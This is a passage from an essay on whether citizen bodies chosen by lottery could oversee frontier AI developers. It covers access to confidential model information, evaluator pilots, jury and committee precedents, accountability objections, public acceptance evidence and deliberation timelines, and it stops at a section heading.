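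The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, obtain access to the models, and appoint independent experts to evaluate them. Everyone involved in applying the Act, including outside individuals, must protect trade secrets and source code. This duty would extend to citizens if the Commission gave them a formal role. The Act doesn't require security clearance for such a role, but it does require members of the scientific panel that advises the Commission to have technical expertise, which excludes most people a lottery would pick.

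California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks but lets them redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. They also send incident reports to the state's emergency office, which doesn't have to release them under the public records law and instead publishes anonymised annual summaries. New York's RAISE Act is broadly similar. Citizens chosen by lottery for an oversight body would see only what other residents see unless a new law named the body as a recipient.

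The companies' own arrangements have recently gone furthest in giving outsiders access. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same promise within hours. By mid-October, six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026).

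OpenAI started with a narrower pilot involving four organisations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work with a handful of models, at OpenAI's premises and on its devices. OpenAI approves each staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and controls its own report. However, OpenAI can request cuts, and the report can't include results from models OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version.

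Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats as essential. But if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts the team, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal messages. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that outside researchers thought the limits might prevent a definite finding.

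These evaluators are specialists whom the company has vetted or chosen, and they have signed its terms. They still don't see everything, and they have no legal right of access. Distrust of lay people therefore isn't the companies' only reason for withholding material, and replacing the citizens with experts would not solve the problem.

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for a joint report, on terms that let any of them withdraw silently before approving what METR could publish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the need for good relationships with the companies affected the design of the exercise and some smaller judgements, such as which redactions to contest. A citizen body with a statutory right to documents would depend less on the companies' goodwill.

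Companies also choose which evaluators to admit and set the thresholds for judging risk. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argue that such evaluators cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. They want a citizens' assembly independent of both companies and states. But that assembly would need someone to tell it whether a company was keeping its commitments, so it too would depend on some form of access.

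### Jurors who keep secrets

American courts entrust secrets to people who don't need security clearance, which conflicts with the premise that only vetted people can handle them. A federal grand jury, which decides whether prosecutors have enough evidence to charge someone, has 16 to 23 members drawn at random from the public. It can demand documents from companies and can serve for up to 18 months, as long as a member of Ostbelgien's first Citizens' Council. Its members swear to keep its proceedings secret and risk punishment for contempt of court if they don't.

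Trial jurors sometimes see classified evidence. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 governs such trials, and the Chief Justice's security procedures under the Act require clearance for court staff who handle the material but expressly do not require any investigation or clearance of jurors. After the verdict, the judge should consider a government request to warn jurors against disclosing what they read. In some trials, jurors and witnesses have looked at documents while the lawyers discussed them only in code, to keep the secret parts from the public in the courtroom.

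Courts can show jurors confidential material because they limit the risk in other ways. A trial jury is small, a judge supervises it, and it sees a few documents that lawyers have argued over in advance. The government can also drop the case rather than disclose them. A permanent AI body would see more material over a longer period, and new members would keep joining. The jury precedents support showing lay people selected documents for a particular decision, but they are much weaker support for giving every member routine access to a company's files.

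Cases of jurors leaking classified evidence are hard to find, but this isn't strong evidence that jurors keep secrets, because such trials are rare and leaks are often impossible to trace. Leaks from grand juries are better known, though the source isn't always a juror. When the *San Francisco Chronicle* published secret grand jury testimony about steroids by the baseball player Barry Bonds and others, the source was a defence lawyer, who went to prison.

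One grand jury leak is closer to the AI case. In 1989 a Denver grand jury began investigating environmental crimes at Rocky Flats, a plant that made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons. In 1992 prosecutors settled with Rockwell, the plant's former operator, which pleaded guilty and paid an $18.5 million fine. Many jurors had wanted to charge individuals. They wrote their own report, which the judge refused to publish, and that autumn a version appeared in the Denver newspaper *Westword*.

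The leak revealed the jurors' conclusions, not weapons designs, and the jurors had reason to think that officials were suppressing those conclusions. Members of a citizen body may likewise be most likely to break secrecy when they have no lawful way to complain. If so, a right to take disputes to a judge or a legislative committee could prevent more leaks than background checks would.

### Lay members of drug committees

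Committees that evaluate medicines are a longer-running example. NICE, whose Citizens Council advised on general values, has separate committees that recommend whether the health service should pay for particular treatments, and lay people sit on them as full members. Drug companies often offer the health service confidential discounts, and the committees need the real price to judge value for money, so part of each meeting is closed to the public. Lay members stay for the closed part, under the same duty of confidentiality as the doctors and economists.

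Lay members of NICE's committees have worked with trade secrets for years without companies refusing to take part. However, the committees choose these members by application and interview, which a body selected by lottery couldn't do. A leak would also do limited harm, since revealing a discount weakens a company's bargaining position in other countries but doesn't endanger anyone. This precedent supports sharing a developer's commercial information with citizens, but it provides no evidence on sharing information that could endanger people if leaked.

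When the European Medicines Agency publishes clinical reports on new medicines, the company, not committee members, must justify any secrecy. It can propose to black out commercially confidential passages but must give a reason for each, and the agency decides. Companies proposed many more redactions than the agency accepted, and commercial redactions affected only a tiny fraction of the pages published in the first year. Companies evidently request some unnecessary secrecy, although a clinical report contains fewer dangerous details than a test of a model's ability to design weapons.

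### Overseers who couldn't get the files

Civilian police boards can have a duty to investigate but no quick way to obtain evidence. In April 2019 a New York police officer shot Kawaski Trawick, who was alone in his own apartment. The Civilian Complaint Review Board, which investigates complaints against the police, asked for the officers' body-camera footage. The department withheld it for about a year and a half while its own inquiry continued. The board eventually brought disciplinary charges, but a departmental judge found that the deadline had passed, and in 2024 the police commissioner decided against any punishment.

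Vetting the board's members would have made no difference, because distrust was not the reason the police withheld the footage. The board needed a right to the footage and a deadline that paused while the department held it back. The same rule would suit AI. If a law gave citizens 60 days to object to a release, the count should pause when they request a document and resume when they receive it. Otherwise a developer could withhold documents until the deadline passed.

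### What vetting would do to the lottery

Some ways of vetting lottery members would distort the sample far more than others. American security clearance looks at foreign relatives, debts and past drug use, among other things, so immigrants and poorer people would fail or decline to take part more often. If a group made up 15 per cent of the population, and 60 per cent of its members passed compared with 90 per cent of everyone else, it would make up only about 10.5 per cent of the people available for selection. Organisers could reserve seats to restore the group's share, but only members who had passed could fill them, and their views might be quite different from those of the rest of the group.

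The lottery loses far more people who don't reply or decline than it would lose to security clearance. If organisers write to 1,000 households and 90 people accept, a check that removes 20 of them adds little to the 910 already lost. The stronger objection to clearance is that a security service decides whom to exclude, usually without explaining why, whereas people who decline an invitation exclude themselves.

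In 1978, during a British trial of three men under the Official Secrets Act, the defence discovered that the authorities had vetted the potential jurors. The foreman turned out to be a former soldier in the SAS, an elite army unit, and the judge had to discharge the jury. Vetting had not produced a jury that people could regard as neutral. Prosecutors in England and Wales can still ask for checks against security records in a few kinds of case, but only with the Attorney General's personal approval.

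Time is another cost. An American top-secret clearance can easily take six months, a third of an 18-month term.

A narrower check would do less damage. A citizen body could exclude people who work for a developer, hold a significant number of its shares or live with someone who does. These rules would affect few people and make the sample more independent of the companies. Anthropic expects its evaluators not to hold equity in the company they evaluate, a condition most lottery members would already meet. Organisers could publish the criteria, count how many people in each group failed, and replace those people with similar ones from the same draw.

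METR's precautions suggest vetting is a fairly small part of protecting secrets. METR (2026) describes background and reference checks for new staff, but most of its system concerns what they do after they join. New staff get one-to-one training that includes mock questioning. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, refers to unreleased models by codename, and lets only the researchers involved in an evaluation see what the model wrote. Lottery members could get the same training and would face the same limits.

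The risk of a leak depends as much on the number of people with access as on their reliability. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access has a 1 per cent chance of leaking in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak among *n* people is 1 − 0.99*ⁿ*, which gives about 6 per cent for a team of six, 21 per cent for a council of 24 and 63 per cent for a council of 100. Rotation raises the risk because former members remember what they saw. A council of 100 with two-year terms would have 500 current and former members after ten years. Professionals leak too, as the leak of the LLaMA weights showed, so the case for restricting access to a small group doesn't depend on citizens being less trustworthy than professionals.

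### Ways to share the material

If a large body shouldn't see everything, it can still use several partial forms of access.

| Arrangement | Who sees the originals | Cost in representativeness | Cost in public checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secure reading room | Every member who visits | Favours members who read confidently and can travel | Outsiders see nothing and members can't discuss it freely |
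| Cleared sub-panel | Perhaps ten members | Small groups lose their seats, and vetting skews the rest | Even the other members must take its word |
| Independent technical staff | Staff only | None in the choice of members, but specialists make more of the judgements | Neither members nor the public can check answers |
| Public summary with reasons for omissions | Whoever writes and reviews it | None | Everyone sees the gaps but not what was in them |

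From early 2016, the German government let members of parliament read draft texts of TTIP, a proposed trade deal between Europe and the United States, in a guarded room. They had to hand in their phones, could stay for about two hours and couldn't copy passages. Many complained that they could hardly make sense of long legal texts without their advisers. In May 2016, Greenpeace published a large batch of the documents anyway, from a source it did not name.

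Lay members would struggle with technical files, so an AI reading room should have independent specialists present to answer questions. It should be away from the developer's premises so that the company can't see which documents members open. This arrangement would suit something like a twenty-page incident report, but not months of training logs.

Limiting access to a cleared sub-panel of ten lowers the risk of leaks but represents fewer people. Ten members can guarantee a seat only to groups that make up at least 10 per cent of the population, compared with 1 per cent for the full panel of 100. The other 90 members would also have to trust ten colleagues who might gradually come to share the outlook of the officials and companies they met in private. Members could prevent a permanent inner circle by drawing the ten by lot for each case. However, more people would then learn secrets, and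 anyone who needed full government clearance might not get it in time, so the lottery suits trade secrets better than classified files.

Independent technical staff could read everything and answer members' questions, much as special advocates do in British courts. Special advocates are security-cleared lawyers who see secret evidence on behalf of someone who isn't allowed to see it, such as a person facing deportation. After seeing it, they generally can't speak to that person about the case without permission. They have long complained that this stops them from asking about what they most need to know. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that a detainee must at least learn enough about the allegations to give the advocate effective instructions.

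At a minimum, members of a citizen body would need staff to tell them what kind of evidence exists, what it bears on, how confident staff are and what staff were unable to examine. An answer such as "the model passed" wouldn't tell members enough to ask a good follow-up question.

The cleared sub-panel could also check the staff by drawing ten of their answers at random and reading the evidence behind each. If staff had misrepresented one answer in ten, the sub-panel would find at least one such answer about 65 per cent of the time, and if they had misrepresented a quarter, about 94 per cent. This assumes that members would recognise a misleading answer from the evidence, which is optimistic for subtle cases, so an outside specialist chosen by the members could sit with them. Because staff would not know in advance which answers would be examined, the check would make them more careful with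 every answer.

**Public summaries.** A summary that gives a reason for every omission is the only one of these arrangements that helps people outside the body. METR's report on Anthropic is a good model but also shows the limits. METR could state its main conclusions freely, disclose that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they hid. Readers learned that METR had seen persuasive evidence, but had to decide whether to believe METR without seeing that evidence themselves.

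A further weakness is that the company decided what to remove, whereas in an American trial with classified evidence, a judge decides. The government can substitute a summary for a document only if the judge finds that it leaves the defendant with "substantially the same ability to make his defense". If the government withholds the evidence against the judge's decision, the judge can dismiss the charge or rule against the government on the point the evidence concerned.

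A law on citizen oversight could require a judge or independent official to compare a developer's summary of confidential information with the original and determine whether members could reach substantially the same decision from the summary. A developer that refused to supply a fair summary could keep the information secret, but members would treat any safety claim that depended on it as unproven.

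## Accountability compared with elected bodies

When members treat a company's safety claim as unproven, they impose a consequence on the company. Its executives could fairly ask who can impose consequences on the members, and critics of sortition say that nobody can.

Accountability consists of a duty to explain one's conduct and the possibility of sanction. Arguments about bodies chosen by lottery usually add a third element, authorisation, in which people first give someone the power to act for them.

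In elected bodies, voters choose their representatives, who have to defend their records and can be voted out. The risk of losing also gives politicians a reason to explain themselves even when no rule requires it.

Members of a body chosen by lottery are authorised indirectly, by the legislators who create the body or by a referendum approving its use. Landemore has suggested repeating such a referendum at intervals. Members can explain their decisions, and a law could oblige them to, but they face no electoral sanction. Vandamme points out that they can't seek another term and mostly belong to no party, so an unhappy public can hurt their reputation and self-esteem but not their careers.

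### Lafont and Urbinati's argument

Lafont and Urbinati, in *Why Citizens’ Assemblies should not have Decision-making Power*, answer Nicolaidis's proposal for a permanent European assembly. The two political theorists argue roughly as follows:

1. Other citizens give the members no mandate to decide one way rather than another, and can't vote them out afterwards.
2. Members decide as they see fit after hearing evidence and deliberating. Other citizens do neither, so the members' views will predictably come to differ from the public's.
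3. When they differ, other citizens have no way to make the members follow the public's view, and no good reason to trust the members' view over their own.
4. If the decision binds them anyway, they are deferring blindly to a few strangers, which is not democratic.

Suppose most voters want a pause on some type of AI system, and a citizen panel allows the system after four weekends of evidence. The panel may be right, but a voter who disagrees didn't hear the evidence and can't remove the panel's members. On this view, inviting public comments would not help much, because members could ignore them or pick the ones they already agreed with.

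Lafont and Urbinati also raise a dilemma about what happens when the body and parliament disagree. If parliament has the final say, the body only advises, which is the weak role Nicolaidis wanted to avoid. If the body has the final say, a few people picked by lot overrule the representatives everyone else elected.

The third step is the most doubtful. People obey court judgments without having heard the evidence, and few would call this blind obedience. Lafont herself accepts that citizens can trust those whose judgement they have reasons to trust. A permanent body could give them such reasons by building up a record, which a one-off assembly can't do. Rotation weakens this reply, because a good record under one set of members is only modest evidence about the next set, though it is better evidence about the rules and the staff, which stay in place.

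Lafont and Urbinati would keep citizens' assemblies but have many of them review proposals from civil society groups that had gathered a modest number of signatures. The assemblies would improve and rank the proposals, then send them to the authorities, who would have to discuss them, or in some cases to a referendum. Oregon's panels, which assess citizens' proposals for voters, come close to this. The design also addresses another of their complaints, that the public ignores citizen panels because it has no role in them.

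### Accountability without elections

Some defenders of sortition reply that accountability matters less than critics suppose. On Vandamme's account, Landemore sees accountability as part of good governance and not as a condition of democracy, so designers should first find the institutions that include people most equally and then make those as accountable as they can. Alexander Guerrero thinks it matters more that decision-makers respond to what people want. Hennig, who campaigns for lotteries in government and wrote the 2019 chapter *Who Needs Elections?*, holds that elections provide less accountability than their defenders believe.

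There is a fair amount of evidence that elections are a weak form of accountability. Vandamme cites research showing that many voters know little about what their representatives do, or even who they are, and that they reward or punish politicians for droughts, floods and the state of the economy just before polling day. Some politicians don't stand again, so voters can't remove them at the next election.

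The wish for re-election can also distort judgement. A politician has reason to prefer measures whose benefits appear before the next election and to avoid those whose drawbacks do. Politicians therefore have reason to avoid precautions against AI accidents, which burden companies and their customers immediately, while nobody notices the accidents they prevent. Members chosen by lottery don't face re-election, so they can take a longer view, but this doesn't show that they would use that freedom well.

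Vandamme's own reply is that accountability doesn't always need formal sanctions. The threat of dismissal makes sense for posts that bring great power and temptation, such as a minister's, but having to give reasons and face public criticism may be enough for people who are likely to be motivated to do the job properly. One advantage of this kind of accountability over elections is that people without a vote can also demand an explanation. Decisions about an American company's model affect people in Kenya and people not yet born, none of whom can vote in an American election.

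But Vandamme doesn't think the failings of elections answer the objection. Politicians who want re-election at least try not to be caught breaking widely shared norms, and parties have reasons to keep their members in line. If accountability is already fragile, reducing it further is dangerous. This seems right, and the danger grows with the body's power. Having to explain its decisions may be enough for a panel that publishes advice, but members of a panel that could block a product worth billions would face the temptations that make sanctions necessary.

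### Restricting the body to negative powers

Smith and Owen, in *Rotation, task definition and an increased membership*, favour citizen juries but accept that juries are not accountable in the way elected institutions are to voters. They would therefore limit juries to negative powers, which let them question, delay, send back or demand reasons without making the final decision. Juries could still put new subjects on the agenda, review draft laws and check how officials carry them out. Smith and Owen consider the limit on juries' powers right for now, and say more work on legitimacy would be needed before juries became the final arbiters.

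Requiring a parliament to reconsider a bill offers a way between the two sides of Lafont and Urbinati's dilemma. The parliament can pass the bill again, so the few don't overrule the many, but it has to do so in public and give reasons, which means citizen overseers do more than advise.

Nicolaidis, in *A Permanent Citizens’ Assembly is not a Magic Wand for Europe*, concedes that there is "no easy answer" to why people would find it democratic for a few to exercise power over them. On this revised view, the assembly's primary function could be to hold other institutions to account, and the EU's Council and Commission would have to respond to its reports. Nicolaidis still asks why the assembly shouldn't have a veto, since several EU institutions can already block decisions. Anyone persuaded by Smith and Owen would answer that a veto is a final decision whenever the people using it are content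 with the status quo.

How much a power to delay differs from a veto depends on whom it delays. A government loses little by waiting three months to adopt a rule, but a developer that has to wait that long to release a model may lose its lead, and if the body could keep renewing the delay, it would in effect have a veto. A workable law would allow one delay of fixed length for each release and then leave the decision to a regulator or minister. A power to demand reasons raises fewer difficulties, since a company that has to explain publicly why it thinks a model is safe enough can still release it.

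### Who else decides about AI

Lafont and Urbinati compare the lottery body with a parliament, which is the right comparison for a European assembly that might make laws. But legislators rarely decide how a particular AI model is built or released.

| Who decides | Who authorises them | Who can demand an explanation | What can happen to them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Member of Congress | Voters | Voters, journalists and opponents | Defeat at the next election |
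| Developer's chief executive | The company's board | The board, and officials where a law requires disclosure | Dismissal by the board, fines, lawsuits |
| Head of a federal regulator | The president | Congress and the courts | Dismissal by the president |
| Outside evaluator | Usually the company that admits it | Readers of its reports | Loss of access, funding or reputation |
| Citizen body | Legislators, then a lottery | Whoever the law names | Public criticism, loss of its powers |

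Voters can directly remove only the member of Congress, and the bills now before Congress wouldn't change this much. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals that would each set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, where unelected officials would set tests for advanced models and could block dangerous ones. The strictest, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require the regulator's approval before any advanced model is released.

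A critic can reply that the regulator still answers indirectly to voters, who choose a president who can dismiss the regulator and who may lose votes for appointing a bad one. When members are chosen by lottery, nobody can dismiss them for a foolish decision. This difference is real but smaller than it looks, because the legislature can narrow or repeal the body's powers, and a voter who wants to punish a president for one regulatory decision has to weigh it against everything else the president has done.

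Trial juries are an older exception. They give no reasons for their verdicts and cannot be punished for them, yet few people think this makes them undemocratic. One explanation is that jurors apply a law written by elected people to one set of facts. A citizen body that reviewed whether a developer had kept its safety commitments would do something similar. A body that set the limits itself would be closer to a legislature, so the objection is strongest there. This is a problem for supporters of sortition, because setting general limits is also the job that requires the least confidential information and is least disrupted by rotating members.

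### Voters and AI in the 2026 midterms

The November 2026 US midterm elections tested whether voters can hold anyone to account for AI. The Democrats won control of Congress after a campaign in which AI was more prominent than ever before. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and state governors' races with advertising that called for holding technology companies to account, compared with two Democratic advertisements mentioning Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the large technology companies and wants Democrats to believe that the message works, but the count is still informative because campaigns test their messages before paying to broadcast them.

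Voters, however, said they were mostly deciding on other grounds. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports a New York Times/Siena poll in which fewer than 0.5 per cent named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote, compared with 22 per cent for the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3 per cent called AI the country's most important problem. AI probably also influenced votes indirectly, through worries about jobs, electricity bills and corruption.

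Analysts disagree somewhat about how much AI affected the 2026 midterms. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that opposition to data centres helped to shape key races. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans backed by the AI industry's campaign groups lost. Many other Republicans also lost that night, so this is weak evidence that voters were punishing the industry.

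The clearest results came from ballot measures. Hashim reports that voters passed more than 30 measures to restrict data centres. Each measure dealt only with data centres, which are buildings in known places. No ballot included a vote on whether a company should have released a particular model, and the executives who made those decisions weren't candidates.

Electoral pressure is also slow. In September, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cited a poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. That week, President Trump dismissed calls for regulation as a "conspiracy". Hashim thinks the Democratic victory has made strong legislation much more likely. But in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) do not expect voters to judge politicians' record on AI until 2028.

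Elections give Americans some control over the general direction of AI policy and almost none over individual models. An unelected citizen body that reviewed companies' conduct would take little control away from voters, but one that set binding limits for the whole industry would be deciding matters that voters now have some influence over.

### Whether other people accept the decisions

Lafont and Urbinati argue about whether people have good reason to accept a lottery body's decisions. Surveys can only show whether they do.

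*Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?* (Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger, 2024) reports a survey of 6,057 people in the United States, Ireland and Finland. After watching a video and reading arguments about citizen panels, each person chose five times between two imaginary panels whose features varied at random. Respondents were 4.1 percentage points less likely to choose a panel that made binding decisions than one that advised elected officials. They were 5.7 points more likely to choose a panel that mixed citizens with politicians than one made up of citizens alone. They were about as likely to choose a panel whose recommendations went to a referendum as an advisory one.

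Goldberg and colleagues conclude that people are "very reluctant" to give such panels power, but a four-point gap does not support such strong language. However, the results were nearly identical in the three countries, and people who had taken part in a panel or who trusted other citizens were more open to binding decisions but still did not prefer them. Between 40 and 50 per cent of respondents had never heard of citizen panels, so many of these answers were first impressions.

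Americans who live with such panels do not especially trust them either. Már and Gastil (2021), in *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?*, ran survey experiments in three states on reviews of the kind Oregon holds. On average, respondents were unsure about the panels or leaned towards distrust. Trust was higher among people of colour than among white respondents, and higher among poorer people than richer ones. People of colour and poorer people may have less reason to be satisfied with elected politicians.

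The harder test is whether people accept a decision they dislike. In an experiment reported in *Scaling Up?*, Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022) asked 1,309 people in Ireland for their views on a policy, then described an invented decision that went the other way. Some descriptions included a citizen panel and others didn't. Where there was a panel, either parliament or voters in a referendum followed or overruled its advice.

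In the experiment, people on the losing side were more willing to accept a decision, and thought the process fairer, if a panel had recommended it. This benefit largely disappeared when the panel had taken their side and been overruled, whether by parliament or by the voters. The gains were mainly among people with little trust in politics. Parliament or the voters made the final decision in every version, so the experiment did not test how people would react to losing if the panel's decision were final.

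In 2022, a climate assembly of 100 people living or working in Luxembourg made 56 recommendations. Paulis, Pilet and colleagues (2025), in *When climate assemblies call for stringent climate mitigation policies*, then asked 1,777 people who had not taken part about five of the stricter ones, such as lower speed limits and a law to reduce livestock. Average acceptance was 4.0 on a scale from 0 to 10. Respondents' agreement with the proposals mattered most by far, and each extra point of agreement went with 0.88 of a point more acceptance.

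Respondents' opinions of citizens' assemblies made no significant difference overall to their willingness to see the proposals carried out. But among those who disliked the proposals, respondents who thought assemblies were fair were significantly more willing. This is a correlation, so it can't show that running a fair assembly would win over opponents. People who think well of assemblies may be more willing to accept public decisions in general.

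Whether people accept a panel's decision also depends on who sits on the panel. In a further experiment with 1,308 people, Germann found that involving a citizen panel raised the perceived legitimacy of a decision, but that even minor biases in its composition mattered. The Loop's *How minipublics can help democracy* describes research on a panel that considered whether Northern Ireland should stay in the United Kingdom. People outside the panel cared most that it included members who shared the trait most relevant to the question, in this case being unionist or nationalist. On AI, the relevant trait might be whether someone fears the technology or expects to lose a job to it. If organisers balance a panel only for age, sex, region and education, many people could feel that nobody like them took part.

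Assembly members accept defeat more easily than outsiders do. The National Civic League's *Why Even the “Losers” Embraced the Outcome* summarises a study of a June 2023 assembly of about 100 people, whose members accepted the results even when they had lost. Unlike outsiders, they had heard the other side's reasons, which gives some support to Lafont and Urbinati's second step.

None of these studies followed people through a series of decisions by the same body, but a permanent overseer would make many. Experiments on referendums suggest that people become less accepting of the results each time they lose. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might accept one unwelcome ruling from a citizen body but lose faith in it after several.

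### Testing the substitutes

A duty to reply, like the one on Ostbelgien's parliament, makes politicians answer to the citizen body but does not make that body answer to the public. It helps accountability indirectly, because it leaves the final decision with politicians, whom voters can remove, and puts that decision on the record.

A government can reply to a panel's recommendations without following them. Luxembourg's government reviewed all 56 recommendations and added five entirely new measures to its climate plan, but it raised the carbon tax on individuals from €20 to €30 a tonne, where the members had proposed €200. In France, according to figures cited by Germann and colleagues, the government rejected 53 per cent of the climate convention's proposals and weakened or modified another 37 per cent. If their Irish experiment is a guide, a government that overrules a panel this often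 will gain little legitimacy from consulting it. Limiting a body to advice would therefore answer the accountability objection but lose much of the public acceptance that is supposed to justify having one.

For a citizen body overseeing AI, the duty to answer recommendations should also cover developers. A company could be required to answer each recommendation by a fixed date, in a document signed by a named executive, and a regulator could fine it for missing the deadline. The public and the citizen body, not the regulator, would judge the quality of the answer.

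Publishing reasons is the easiest of the substitutes to adopt, although reasons that rest on confidential test results will have gaps. Publishing how each member voted is riskier. Vandamme warns that members who become public figures are easier to pressure, and that having to defend a position publicly would deter many people from serving. About 40 per cent of Americans say they are afraid of speaking in public, and the share is probably higher in disadvantaged groups. A body could publish its reasons, the vote totals and the minority's objections while keeping individual ballots secret.

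Members can take an oath or sign a code of conduct that covers conflicts of interest, and a second group chosen by lot could judge alleged breaches, as Landemore has proposed. Such rules allow members to be sanctioned for misconduct, such as taking a developer's money, but not for honestly making a terrible decision.

Some countries let voters recall politicians, removing them before their term ends through a petition and then a vote. Vandamme thinks recall is too harsh for individual members chosen by lottery, who did not seek the job, and doubts that outsiders would know enough about a member's conduct to use it fairly. Dissolving the whole body is more plausible. Latvia, Slovakia and six Swiss cantons allow voters to dissolve elected assemblies.

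Recall would work less well on a lottery body. Gathering signatures and holding a vote might take nine months, which is half of an 18-month term. Voters who remove a government can elect the opposition, but a new lottery draws from the same population, and its members may well reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. A rich company could also pay for the petition. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Leading the Future, the industry-backed campaign group, was struggling before the midterms, but a recall vote about an obscure panel would be much cheaper to influence than a Senate race.

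**Referendums.** Letting voters reverse a decision makes more sense than letting them remove the people who made it. In the Irish experiment, respondents found a referendum considerably more legitimate than a decision by parliament, even though the outcome went against them in both cases. Voters do sometimes reject a panel's work, as in British Columbia, where they turned down a new electoral system that a citizens' assembly had proposed. The data centre measures suggest that Americans can settle concrete questions about AI at the ballot box. But the United States has no national referendum, and no electorate could vote on every model release, so referendums suit only general limits, mainly at state level.

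An outside auditor could check that the organisers followed the rules, then return several years later to compare the citizen body's decisions with what happened. The auditor might find that models the members allowed had caused harm they were warned about, or that a safeguard they insisted on achieved nothing. By then the members responsible would have left, so the findings couldn't be used to punish them. But the audit could still give legislators better grounds than a poll for widening or narrowing the body's powers, if the auditor could read the records of closed sessions.

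## The pace of deliberation and the pace of AI

Unlike an auditor, the people making a decision usually can't wait several years to see how it turned out. If a citizen panel concludes in June that a model needs another safeguard, but the developer replaced that model in April, the conclusion comes too late to protect the model's users.

Critics argue that deliberation is too slow for AI because lay people need months to learn a subject and reach a considered view, organisers can't cut this time much without spoiling the result, and AI changes the question sooner than that. Most defenders answer by speeding up the body or by giving it work that can wait. Landemore and Tang instead object that the critics treat the speed of AI development as something nobody can change.

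### Three delays

A citizens' body takes time to convene and deliberate, and a government then takes time to respond. The table gives these delays for three assemblies, including the European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience, which finished on 22 November 2026. The convening times are measured from slightly different events, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Assembly | Convening | Deliberating | Response |
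| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French climate convention | 5 months from the president's announcement in April 2019 | 8½ months, to June 2020 | First reply after 8 days, climate law after 14 months |
| Irish Citizens' Assembly on abortion | 3 months from parliament's resolution in July 2016 | 5 months, November 2016 to April 2017 | Referendum after 13 months, new law after 20 |
| European Citizens' Panel | 4 months from the start of recruitment in May 2026 | 2 months, September to November 2026 | Pending |

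Strikes and the pandemic lengthened the French convention, which met for seven weekends. The Paris city council voted to create its permanent assembly in October 2021 and adopted the assembly's citizen bill on homelessness in July 2024, but it is hard to tell how much of those 33 months the bill itself took, because the assembly also spent time getting started and doing other work.

The European panel's timeline is the easiest to measure. Mehr Demokratie's *EU Citizens' Panel to strengthen democracy* (2026) reports that recruiters began knocking on doors in 150 randomly chosen places on 22 May. The members first met 17 weeks later, on 18 September, and held three weekend sessions, the second of them online. About 150 people then delivered 23 recommendations, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*. The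 process took 184 days from the start of recruitment, including nine days in session.

The European Commission's *European Citizens’ Panel to deliver recommendations for strengthening EU democracy* promises that the recommendations will feed directly into its work but sets no date for a reply. An earlier panel, on fairness between generations, first met on 12 September 2025, and the Commission presented a strategy on the subject less than six months later, on 5 March 2026, according to Mehr Demokratie's *EU citizens' assemblies*. However, Agence Europe's *European Commission brought together 150 citizens to devise a strategy* shows that the Commission had already planned a strategy for 2026 and held the panel to contribute to it. Citizens get a faster answer when they report shortly before a decision that officials already have to make.

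A permanent body has to be founded only once, which took about twenty months in Ostbelgien, but having one doesn't necessarily make it faster to convene the next panel. The Commission has run citizen panels since 2022, and the one that began in March 2026 was the eighth, according to The Brussels Times' *EU randomly recruits 150 citizens to shape crisis preparedness* (2026). Although its contractors are experienced, the autumn panel still needed 17 weeks because the Commission draws new members for every topic, as Ostbelgien does for its assemblies.

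A body can skip selecting members by lot only if its members are already serving. The Irish assembly used the same group for several topics. It finished its work on abortion in late April 2017 and began on ageing about seven weeks later, in early June.

Permanence does much less to shorten the wait for a response. Ostbelgien's parliament took 16 months to finish dealing with its sixth assembly's recommendations, even with a standing procedure and a Council whose job includes chasing replies.

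### How quickly the questions change

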